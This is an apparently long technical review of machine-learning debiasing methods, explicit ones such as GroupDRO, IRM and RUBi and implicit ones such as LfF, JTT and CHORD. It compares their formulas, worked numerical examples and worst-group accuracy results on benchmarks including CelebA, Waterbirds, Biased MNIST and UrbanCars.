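**Learning Not to Learn** tries to remove the bias variable from the representation. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the bias variable from z, and the encoder learns to make it fail. If L_y is the loss on the class and L_b the adversary's loss, the adversary minimises L_b while the encoder minimises

L_y − λL_b.

Training reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the encoder. An entropy term also regularises the adversary's predictions.

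The difficulty is that the bias variable is correlated with the class. In the scaled-down CelebA example, 94% of blond people are women, compared with half of the non-blond people. A representation that recorded only hair colour would still reveal something about gender, and the adversary would penalise it for that. Pushed far enough, this method must discard some of the information it needs for the task. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, use a penalty that avoids this conflict by comparing men and women only within the same class:

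(1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, men) − μ(c, women)‖² / d,

where μ is the average representation of a group and C is now the number of classes. The penalty is zero when the two averages coincide in every class, although the representation may still contain information about gender in other forms.

**RUBi** (Reduction of Unimodal Biases) adds a branch that predicts the class from the bias alone. In the original version, built for visual question answering, this branch received only the question. Shrestha and colleagues gave it the bias annotation instead. During training, RUBi multiplies the main network's class scores by numbers between 0 and 1 from the bias-only branch. Suppose that for men the branch gives 0.95 for "non-blond" and 0.05 for "blond", and that for two men, one blond and one not, the main network gives the correct class a score of 2 and the other class a score of 1. Without the multiplication,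 the loss would be 0.31 for each man. With it, the loss is 0.15 for the non-blond man and 1.21 for the blond man, so the example that the bias-only branch misclassifies has about eight times the loss. RUBi discards the extra branch after training.

**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in several environments, such as photographs from different sources. The usual approximation, IRMv1, is

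min over θ of Σ_e [ L_e(ŷ) + λ ‖∇_w L_e(w·ŷ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where L_e is the loss in environment e, ŷ stands for the network's class scores, and w is a single number that multiplies them. The gradient shows whether making all the predictions more or less confident would lower the loss in that environment. In a simple case with two classes and equal confidence on every image, it is proportional to confidence minus accuracy. Suppose gender predicts hair colour correctly 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A network that relies on gender cannot have the right confidence in both, so it pays a penalty. One that relies on hair and is 92% accurate in both can avoid it.

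Shrestha and colleagues used the groups as environments, which may have put IRM at a disadvantage. Every image in a group has the same class, so even a network that classified every image correctly by its hair would lower its loss by becoming more confident in that class. The penalty therefore separates the good feature from the bad one less clearly. They also cite later work showing that such objectives can fail to find the invariant features.

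### Why a single yes-or-no bias is the easiest case

With one two-valued bias there are only four groups, and in CelebA even the smallest, with 1,387 images, is large enough to estimate its loss well. If a network classifies about half of a group correctly, its accuracy measured on a random sample of that size has a standard error of 1.3 points. The standard error is 6.7 points for 56 images, the size of the smallest group in Waterbirds, and would be 16 points for the ten images per class in UrbanCars that conflict with both biases. Upweighting and GroupDRO increase the weight of the smallest groups most, so they also amplify this noise.

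Training can also sample each group often when there are few of them. An ordinary batch of 128 CelebA images contains about one blond man, while a batch balanced over four groups contains 32. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on GroupDRO's error that is roughly proportional to m/√T, where m is the number of groups and T the number of training steps. Achieving the same bound with 64 groups would therefore take over 256 times as many steps as with four. This is only a rough indication, because neural networks do not satisfy the bound's assumptions.

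GroupDRO has some tolerance for badly chosen groups. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with lipstick in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. GroupDRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct annotation and 37.8% for standard training. However, the experiment had only one bias to correct, and lipstick is a good proxy for gender.

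### The 2021 comparison on CelebA

Shrestha and colleagues ran five explicit methods on CelebA with the same network, a ResNet-18, and chose the settings of each by its unbiased accuracy on the validation set. Their results were:

| Method | Unbiased accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3 |
| Upweighting | 87.4 |
| GroupDRO | 88.5 |
| RUBi | 87.2 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 79.2 |
| IRM | 79.8 |

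The three methods that emphasized rare groups more gained seven to eight points, while the two that tried to change the representation gained nothing. Each figure comes from one run, so the order of the top three means little. Those three were also the most sensitive to tuning. Their accuracy on blond men varied widely when Shrestha and colleagues changed how much each group counted in choosing the settings.

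As accuracy on blond faces rose, accuracy on non-blond faces also fell. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods tilt predictions towards one side or the other and do not learn the real signal, even in this simple setting. That conclusion seems somewhat too strong. Non-blond people outnumber blond people 5.7 to one in CelebA, and giving the four groups equal weight raises the blond share of the total weight from 15% to 50%. Any classifier would then label more of the doubtful cases blond, even one that ignored gender completely. Still, the trade-off shows that higher unbiased accuracy is not in itself evidence that a model relies less on gender.

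Results collected by Gourabathina and colleagues show roughly how much of DFR's gain comes from balancing the classes alone. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes, which requires no gender labels, raised it to 70.4%, and DFR, which balances the groups, raised it to 88.3%. By this comparison, about two-fifths of DFR's gain did not depend on gender labels during training. The split is approximate because the DFR figure comes from its original paper and the other two come from later re-runs.

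### Where explicit methods stand in 2026

In October 2026 Deng and colleagues published new runs of the main methods, averaged over three random seeds. The last row adds their own within-class penalty to GroupDRO. All figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9 | 49.1 | 79.0 |
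| DFR | 80.6 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| GroupDRO with the penalty | 88.0 | 88.5 | 89.9 |

GroupDRO's results are close to the 88.9% and 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019, so seven years of further work have neither overturned the method nor improved on it much. DFR's new ResNet-50 result on CelebA, however, is seven points below the original. Results for standard training vary most. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for Sagawa and colleagues, 69.1% in the results that Gourabathina and colleagues collected, and 79.0% here. The number of points a method is said to gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

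IRM remains well behind. Gourabathina and colleagues list it at 63.0% on CelebA and 74.5% on Waterbirds, about five points above standard training on each. Their own method needs no group labels in training, but they acknowledge that methods using group labels can be preferable when developers know all the relevant groups.

However, group annotations don't always improve worst-group accuracy. On GRACE, a registry of heart patients that Gourabathina and colleagues grouped by age and sex, standard training reached 93.3%, GroupDRO 90.8% and DFR 86.9%. Standard training's worst-group accuracy was only 1.8 points below its average accuracy, so there was little for an explicit method to correct. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records grouped by race and gender, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 76.2%.

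A network with high worst-group accuracy can also still contain information about the bias. Deng and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a ResNet-18 that GroupDRO had trained on CelebA, then trained a new last layer on the ordinary, biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got from a network without debiasing. A separate classifier could predict gender from the frozen features 92.5% of the time. With the within-class penalty added, the new last layer reached 64.1% and the gender classifier's accuracy fell to 72.2%. Deng and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that GroupDRO's original last layer relied on gender. But developers who fine-tune such a network on biased data could lose most of the protection that the annotations provided.

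## How do implicit methods find a bias that nobody has annotated?

Most implicit methods assume that a network learns the bias earlier or more easily than the intended feature. They train a network that relies on the bias, then treat an example as probably bias-conflicting if the network misclassifies it or places it among examples of another class. They need some such assumption because nobody can tell from training data alone which of two predictive features is the bias. On data with one strong bias, the best implicit method of 2026 matches GroupDRO or comes within about three points of it.

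### Easy features come first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested this assumption by swapping the roles of two features. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object usually has its own kind of image distortion. The two features agreed in 99% of the training images. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent:

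| Task | Bias | Biased training data | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.3 | 96.4 |
| Name the colour | Digit | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Name the object | Distortion | 22.7 | 80.0 |
| Name the distortion | Object | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The correlation was equally strong in both directions, but it did serious harm only when the bias was easier to learn than the task. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source each X-ray came from, but a network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia.

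Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. When the bias was harmful, the loss on aligned images soon fell close to zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the aligned ones. A high loss in this early phase therefore suggests that an image conflicts with the bias, although images that are mislabelled or difficult for other reasons also have high losses.

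### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side on the same batches. One is deliberately biased, and its mistakes determine the weights for the other. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss,

GCE(p) = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. For larger q, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, which reduces the influence of examples with a low p.

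With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.96 for a confident example with p = 0.95 and 0.12 for an unconfident one with p = 0.05. The unconfident example still has the larger gradient, because cross-entropy favours it by 19 to 1 to begin with: its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p. But the factor changes the balance between a large group and a small one. Suppose a class has 95 aligned images with p = 0.95 and five conflicting images with p = 0.05. The total gradients are:

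| Loss | 95 aligned images | 5 conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 4.58 | 0.58 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, the conflicting images already have as much influence as the aligned ones, so the network begins to learn from them. The generalised loss gives the aligned images about eight times as much influence as the conflicting ones, so the network keeps relying on the bias.

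The second network minimises ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty,

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D),

where CE_B is the biased network's loss on the example and CE_D the second network's. For an aligned image, the biased network might give the correct class 0.95 and the second network 0.70. The losses are 0.05 and 0.36, so the weight is 0.13. For a conflicting image with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.50, the losses are 3.00 and 0.69 and the weight is 0.81.

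LfF depends on how biased its first network is. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss, LfF's unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than standard training. With ordinary cross-entropy, the first network also learned something about the digits, so its errors no longer clearly separated the two kinds of image.

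### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the two simultaneous networks with two successive ones and dropped the special loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop after T epochs (passes through the data), before it memorises the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
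3. Train a second network in which every example in E counts λ times and every other example counts once.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for T = 40 to 60 epochs, and lower when it trained for far fewer or far more. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ using worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels.

The error set is only a rough guess at the bias-conflicting examples. On Waterbirds it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. About half of it consisted of waterbirds on water, which agree with the bias. Waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, so the first network tends to misclassify them whatever the background. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of JTT's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between classes.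 Which images represented each group in the set hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, accuracy fell by less than a point.

Updating the error set during the second stage made the results worse. With a new set every ten epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%. Liu and colleagues did not determine why.

### A shallow model of language

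In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) applied the same idea to text. They first planted a bias in MultiNLI by adding a number code that stood for a label to 30% of the examples. The code matched the true label in 60% to 90% of these, depending on the version. Early in training, BERT was almost always right on test sentences with a correct code and almost always wrong on those with an incorrect one.

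For real biases, they trained a copy of BERT on a small random sample for several epochs, so that it became confident about surface patterns without learning much else. This shallow model then classified the remaining training examples. If it gave the correct label probability p, one version of the method multiplied that example's loss by 1 − p when training the main model. An example that the shallow model got right with 95% confidence kept a twentieth of its weight.

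They tested the result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "cat caught a mouse" and "mouse caught a cat". BERT's accuracy was 61.5%. Reweighting raised it to 69.2% with a hand-built detector of word overlap and to 68.6% with the shallow model, which had no information about word overlap. On ordinary MultiNLI sentences, however, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4% with the shallow model, but only to 83.5% with the hand-built detector.

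The method could also overcorrect. On PAWS, a test of questions with very similar wording, the F1 score for pairs with different meanings rose from 17.6 to 69.9, but the score for true paraphrases fell from 48.7 to 43.7. On ordinary question pairs, the score for true paraphrases fell by 12 points. The main model apparently gave too little weight to shared words as evidence of shared meaning.

### Inferring environments

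IRM needs training data divided into environments in which the bias has different strengths. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer that division from a reference model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the standard way and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
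3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or GroupDRO.

Suppose the reference model classifies birds entirely by background and is right 95% of the time, with 95% confidence. If the images are divided at random, its confidence matches its accuracy in both environments, so there is no penalty. If one environment contains all the aligned images and the other all the conflicting ones, its accuracy is 100% in the first and 0% in the second. Creager and colleagues prove that this division violates the invariance condition as much as possible when the reference model uses only the bias. A new model can't satisfy the condition by relying on the background, because each background now goes with opposite classes in the two environments.

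On Waterbirds, EIIL combined with GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for GroupDRO with true group labels. EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference model, which Creager and colleagues suspect relied more on the background.

They also showed that EIIL fails when the reference model learns the feature that the new model needs. They varied the share of wrong labels in CMNIST, a two-class version of coloured digits. With many wrong labels, colour predicted the training label better than shape did, so the reference model learned colour and EIIL worked well. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, shape was the better predictor, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL trained the new model to ignore it. With a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the failure came from the reference model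 and not from the inference of environments.

### Repeating the search during training

A classifier may learn different biases at different stages of training, and a search based on one early model can miss those learned later. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) therefore alternates between searching for biases and correcting them. Its method, DebiAN, has a classifier and a second network called the discoverer.

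For images of one class, the discoverer gives each image a probability of belonging to side 1 or side 2. Let P₁ and P₂ be the average probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct class on each side, and n₁ and n₂ the expected numbers of images, out of n. The discoverer minimises

−log |P₁ − P₂| − log(1 − |n₁ − n₂| / n).

The first term favours a split where the classifier does much better on one side than the other. The second penalises sides of unequal size, because otherwise the discoverer could put every image on the same side. The classifier then takes a training step in which each image's loss is weighted by 1 plus the image's probability of being on the worse side, and the cycle repeats.

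The penalty on unequal sides can work against the correct split, because bias-conflicting images are usually a small minority. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for eight waterbirds on water and 0.2 for two on land. Splitting them by background leaves a gap of 0.7 between the sides and a loss of −log(0.7 × 0.4) = 1.27. Moving three of the waterbirds on water to the other side makes the sides equal in size but narrows the gap to 0.28, and the loss is again −log 0.28 = 1.27. In this idealised case, the discoverer's loss does not favour the correct split. The paper acknowledges this trade-off but reports that including the penalty did more good than harm.

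### Spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling does not try to identify conflicting examples. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which introduced the method, traces the problem to the cross-entropy loss. In a two-class task with labels y = ±1 and a network output ŷ, the size of an example's gradient is 1 / (1 + exp(yŷ)). If the background alone brings yŷ to 5, the gradient is only 0.007, so that photograph contributes almost nothing more to learning about the bird. In the paper's terms, one feature starves another when strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

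The remedy replaces the usual penalty on the network's weights with a penalty on its outputs:

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ².

With λ = 0.1, the loss on a single example is lowest when yŷ is about 1.63, which corresponds to 84% confidence. Beyond that point, a larger output raises the penalty more than it lowers the rest of the loss. So if the bird begins to contribute to the output, the background's contribution tends to shrink. The paper shows that, in a simplified model of very wide networks, the penalty removes the coupling through which strong features suppress weak ones. In a small two-dimensional example, the network used both features only with this penalty, and longer training, dropout and ordinary weight decay did not help.

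The penalty does not identify which feature is the bias. It encourages a network to use several features, so the background may keep much of its influence.

### Clusters of samples

Other methods look at where examples lie in a trained network's feature space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, start from the observation that a strong bias pulls conflicting examples away from the rest of their class. Their method, NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features), works on the features of a network with standard training:

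1. Compute the centroid, or average feature vector, of each class. Examples closer to another class's centroid than to their own are outliers.
2. Average the outliers and the remaining examples of each class separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. This gives the small group as much influence as the large one.
3. Learn a scaling of the individual features, shared by all classes, that moves examples towards the midpoint of their own class. Features that carry the bias should shrink.
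4. Train a new last layer on scaled features, drawing equally from the non-outliers and from the outliers that return to their own class after scaling.

A two-feature example shows why this can work. Suppose the first feature is the background, with values of ±2, and the second is the bird, with values of ±1. If their signs agree in 95% of examples, the class centroids are (1.8, 1) and (−1.8, −1). A conflicting example from the first class lies at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from its own centroid and 4.0 from the other, so it is an outlier. Averaging (2, 1) and (−2, 1) gives (0, 1), which cancels the background and keeps the bird.

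The method works only if the bias is strong enough. If the background has size B relative to the bird and agrees with the class with probability ρ, the paper's condition amounts to (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. For ρ = 0.95, B has to exceed only 1.05, but for ρ = 0.6 it has to exceed 2.24. With a weaker bias, conflicting examples stay closer to their own class's centroid, so the method can't identify them. Where the method does apply, the inferred groups matter. On Waterbirds, replacing them with random groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.1% to 74.0%.

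### Combining several feature spaces

Outliers in one feature space can reflect unusual poses or noisy labels as well as a bias. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, extended NSF by looking for the same division in several spaces, which they call views. The extended method, CHORD, works as follows:

1. Compute features for the same examples with the network to be corrected and with several frozen, pretrained encoders. A rescaled version of the network's own features provides one more view.
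2. In each view, split every class into outliers and non-outliers by the centroid rule.
3. Apply each split to the features of the network to be corrected, and learn a scaling that reduces the difference between its two sides.
4. Keep only the examples that are outliers in the network's own features and return to their own class after this scaling. A split that returns no examples has no further effect.
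5. Give each remaining example a weight based on how many views support it, while balancing the classes within each view.
6. Train a new last layer, drawing half of each batch from these weighted examples and half from the network's own non-outliers.

The pretrained encoders are needed only during training. On CelebA, the network's own features alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.3%. Adding the other views raised it to 86.8%, and adding the weights as well raised it to 89.1%.

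The researchers also replaced all the pretrained encoders' splits with random ones of the same size, and accuracy fell to 75.3%, so the encoders contribute real information about the data. However, CHORD discards any conflicting example that is not an outlier in the network's own features, and it needs a network that has already learned the intended feature.

### Why training data alone can't identify the bias

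Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and class labels don't determine which features are stable. A small case with coloured digits shows the problem. Suppose that shape, colour and label each have two values, and that 1,000 images come from two sources, 500 from each. Nobody recorded which image came from which source. The combined data are:

| | Colour matches label | Colour does not match |
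|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 720 | 80 |
| Shape does not match | 180 | 20 |

Shape matches the label in 80% of the images and colour in 90%. At least two histories could have produced this table:

- **Labels follow shape.** Annotators labelled the digits by shape, with 20% errors in both sources. Someone then coloured them to match the label 95% of the time in one source and 85% in the other.
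- **Labels follow colour.** Annotators labelled the digits by colour, with 10% errors in both sources. Shape happened to match the label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.

Suppose the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time in a third source. A classifier that relies on colour will be right 10% of the time if labels follow shape, and 90% of the time if they follow colour. More images of the same kind would not help to choose between the histories, but a record of each image's source would, because it would show whether the reliability of colour or of shape had changed.

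Lin and colleagues show that such an alternative history exists for data of this kind in general. They also tested the problem in practice with two data sets. In CMNIST the label follows shape, and in their own MCOLOR it follows colour. Test accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

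EIIL treated colour as the bias in both, which was right for CMNIST and wrong for MCOLOR. Only IRM, which had the true environments, did well on both. Every implicit method therefore adds an assumption:

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| LfF | The bias is easier to learn than the intended feature |
| JTT | A briefly trained network makes most of its errors in the groups that need more weight |
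| Shallow language model | What a model learns from a small sample is mostly bias |
| EIIL | The reference model relies mainly on the bias |
| DebiAN | The largest gap in the classifier's confidence within a class is due to a bias |
| Spectral decoupling | The intended feature is useful, but a stronger feature is suppressing it |
| NSF | The bias moves conflicting examples closer to another class |
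| CHORD | The bias also does this in the network's own features, and other encoders separate it more clearly |

These assumptions are often reasonable. For example, backgrounds are usually easier to recognise than birds. But nobody can check the assumptions from the training data, and if the intended feature is the easy one, debiasing could make a good classifier worse.

### How close do they come on a single bias?

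*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* and *SAGE*, both from 2026, together compare most of these methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The LfF and SAGE rows come from *SAGE*, except LfF's text results, which come from Liu and colleagues. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with toxicity.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
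|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| LfF | Validation | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| SAGE | None | 89.5 | 85.7 | – | – |
| NSF | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| CHORD | None | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

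On the first three data sets, LfF trails GroupDRO by 7 to 14 points and JTT trails it by 4 to 8. CHORD is slightly ahead of GroupDRO on Waterbirds, level with it on CelebA and 2.4 points behind on MultiNLI. CHORD also leads by more than 10 points on CivilComments, but this is less impressive than it looks because GroupDRO trained there with four broad groups, while the evaluation uses 16 overlapping ones. Liu and colleagues also note that balancing the labels does about as well as GroupDRO on this data set.

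The older implicit methods needed their validation labels. Without them, JTT falls to 40.6% on CelebA and LfF to 24.4%, both below standard training. (*Let Samples Speak* lists JTT as using no validation labels, but Liu and colleagues say plainly that they tuned it with them.)

NSF and CHORD use no group labels, but they fit their corrections to the validation images. In Waterbirds, those images show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so they include far more conflicting examples than the training set. This may have helped both methods there, but it can't explain CHORD's result on CelebA, where the validation set is about as skewed as the training set.

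Chest X-rays from CheXpert are a useful check because most of these methods were not designed around that data set. Worst-group accuracy was 31.2% with standard training, 70.2% with NSF, 71.4% with CHORD and 74.5% with GroupDRO. CHORD thus achieved more than nine-tenths of GroupDRO's improvement without group labels. But average accuracy fell from 89.8% with standard training to 81.6% with CHORD and 78.9% with GroupDRO.

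## Why do explicit methods struggle with several biases even when all are annotated?

Most explicit methods work on groups, and every additional bias multiplies the number of groups. With many biases, most groups contain one image or none, so reweighting has too few images per group to work well. The same methods help a great deal when there are only two biases and every group has some images, although they usually lose some average accuracy. Newer methods avoid part of the problem by treating each bias separately.

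### The 2021 test on Biased MNIST

Shrestha and colleagues gave each of the seven bias variables in Biased MNIST ten possible values. Each variable takes its usual value for the digit in 70% of the training images and one of the other nine, all equally likely, in the rest. In the test images, all ten values are equally likely, so none of the variables helps to predict the digit.

They used the same small convolutional network for every method and averaged the results over three random seeds. Unbiased accuracy in per cent was:

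| Method | Type | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 42.0 |
| Learning Not to Learn | Explicit | 40.6 |
| RUBi | Explicit | 38.9 |
| IRM | Explicit | 38.7 |
| Upweighting | Explicit | 30.1 |
| GroupDRO | Explicit | 27.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | Implicit | 41.3 |
| Learning from Failure | Implicit | 56.6 |

All five explicit methods did worse than standard training. Upweighting and GroupDRO, the best explicit methods on CelebA in the same study, did worst of all.

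However, these figures do not show what full annotation can achieve. They are averages over separate runs, and in each run the explicit methods had annotations for only one of the seven variables. The methods reduced the network's reliance on that variable but not on the others.

In a separate test, Shrestha and colleagues increased the number of annotated variables from one to seven. GroupDRO's accuracy fell from 25.2% to 16.6%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Upweighting's accuracy fell from 21.5% with one variable to 12.6% with three, then rose to 44.0% with seven.

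Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods fail on Biased MNIST even when every bias has a label. This is clearly right for GroupDRO, but upweighting scored two points higher than standard training. That is still a small gain for seven annotations per image, given that Learning from Failure reached 56.6% without any.

### Most groups are empty

With all seven variables annotated, each digit has 10⁷ possible combinations of bias values, which makes 10⁸ groups for the ten digits. (The paper counts 10⁷ because it leaves out the digit.)

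The probability that a training image conflicts with all seven biases is 0.3⁷, or about one in 4,600. An image can conflict with all seven in 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, different ways, and the probability of any particular one is (0.3/9)⁷, or about 5 in 10¹¹. A dataset would need about 22 billion images of each digit to contain, on average, one example of each way.

Suppose there are 5,000 training images of each digit, roughly what MNIST provides. For a single digit, the expected numbers are:

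| Biases in conflict | Training images | Possible groups | Training images per group | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 412 | 1 | 412 | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 1,235 | 63 | 20 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 1,588 | 1,701 | 0.9 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 1,134 | 25,515 | 0.04 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 486 | 229,635 | 0.002 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 125 | 1,240,029 | 0.0001 | 12.4% |
| 6 | 18 | 3,720,087 | 0.000005 | 37.2% |
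| 7 | 1 | 4,782,969 | 0.0000002 | 47.8% |

About 85% of the test images conflict with at least six biases, but only about 19 of the 5,000 training images do. A method that improves accuracy on the training groups therefore helps almost entirely with groups that are rare in the test set. To do well on the test, the network must generalize from images with two or three conflicts to images with six or seven.

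Biased MNIST differs from UrbanCars mainly in the number of biases and values. Its individual biases are about as strong, so their strength does not explain why the data set is so difficult. Although the correlation is 70% in Biased MNIST and 95% in UrbanCars, a value in Biased MNIST is 0.7/(0.3/9) = 21 times as likely with its own digit as with any other digit, and the corresponding ratio in UrbanCars is 19.

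### What empty groups do to the weights

Upweighting divides each image's loss by the size of its group, so only groups that contain images affect the loss. The effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), measures how evenly the total weight is spread across images. It equals the number of images when all weights are the same, and is much smaller when a few images have most of the weight.

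The middle two columns below are calculated for one digit, again with 5,000 training images. The last column shows the accuracy Shrestha and colleagues measured for upweighting.

| Variables annotated | Occupied groups | Effective sample size | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,840 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 540 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 390 | 760 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 890 | 1,320 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 1,520 | 1,960 | 38.8 |
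| 6 | 2,200 | 2,600 | 43.2 |
| 7 | 2,840 | 3,170 | 44.0 |

With two annotated variables, the roughly 450 images that conflict with both receive 81% of the total weight. The network mostly learns from these few images, which it can memorise. With seven, nearly half of the images are alone in their group and have the same weight, so upweighting becomes more like standard training. Each bias still agrees with the digit in about 59% of the weighted data, compared with 70% before weighting. This may be why upweighting with seven annotations ended up close to standard training.

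The last two columns match only roughly. Annotating one variable and annotating five give similar effective sample sizes but very different accuracies, so other factors must also matter. One may be that upweighting a single variable leaves the other six biases at full strength.

GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group, but with seven annotated variables, more than four-fifths of the occupied groups contain a single image. The worst group is then the training image with the highest loss, which could be a badly written or mislabelled digit. The group weights also adapt slowly, because each of the roughly 28,000 occupied groups across the ten digits comes up rarely. The bound that Sagawa and colleagues proved for convex losses would require about 50 million times as many training steps for 28,000 groups as for four.

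GroupDRO can also struggle when there are fewer groups. With one annotated variable there are only 100 groups, all well filled, and it still scored 25.2%. The more likely cause here is that the other six biases had no annotations.

### GQA-OOD: the number of groups is not the whole cause

If empty and tiny groups were the only difficulty, a coarser division of the data should always help. GQA-OOD, the visual question answering data set, allows a test of this, because Shrestha and colleagues defined its groups in several ways. GroupDRO's accuracy was:

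| Definition of the groups | Groups | GroupDRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common or rare answers | 2 | 46.9 |
| Type of answer | 115 | 10.8 |
| Type of answer and main concept | 133,328 | 19.4 |

Standard training scored 44.8%, and GroupDRO with two groups scored slightly higher. But GroupDRO did much worse with 115 groups than with 133,328, so the number of groups can't be the whole explanation.

How the groups divide the data probably matters too. The test set distinguishes common from rare answers to each kind of question, as does the two-group definition, but dividing the data by answer type does not. If most questions about the colour of bags have the answer "black", putting all colour questions in one group leaves "black" as the answer to most of the bag questions. GroupDRO can then give a difficult answer type a large weight without correcting the imbalance within it. The finest division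 at least separates bags from other objects, although its groups are often very small.

The evidence is limited because Shrestha and colleagues ran each GQA-OOD experiment only once. They also chose the settings by training on 10% of the data to save time, which would have left even more of the 133,328 groups empty. In their main results, none of the five explicit methods beat standard training on this task. IRM came closest with 39.3%, and the others scored between 24.1% and 30.0%.

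### UrbanCars: two biases and eight occupied groups

UrbanCars gives a much more favourable picture. It has only eight groups, and even the smallest contains about ten training images. Li and colleagues trained four explicit methods with annotations for both background and object. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Method | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
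|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent training | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| DFR | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

All four methods reduced all three gaps. GroupDRO was right on 75.2% of the images that conflicted with both biases, compared with 28.4% for standard training. Domain-independent training reached 89.4%.

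Domain-independent training uses one shared feature extractor and a separate last layer for each combination of background and object. Each layer is trained only on images with its combination. The layer for urban backgrounds and urban objects cannot use the background to distinguish urban cars from country cars, because the background is always urban. But this layer is trained on 3,610 urban cars and only ten country cars, so it still tends to predict "urban". The layer for country backgrounds and country objects has the opposite tendency. At test time the method adds up the scores of all the layers, so these tendencies largely cancel.

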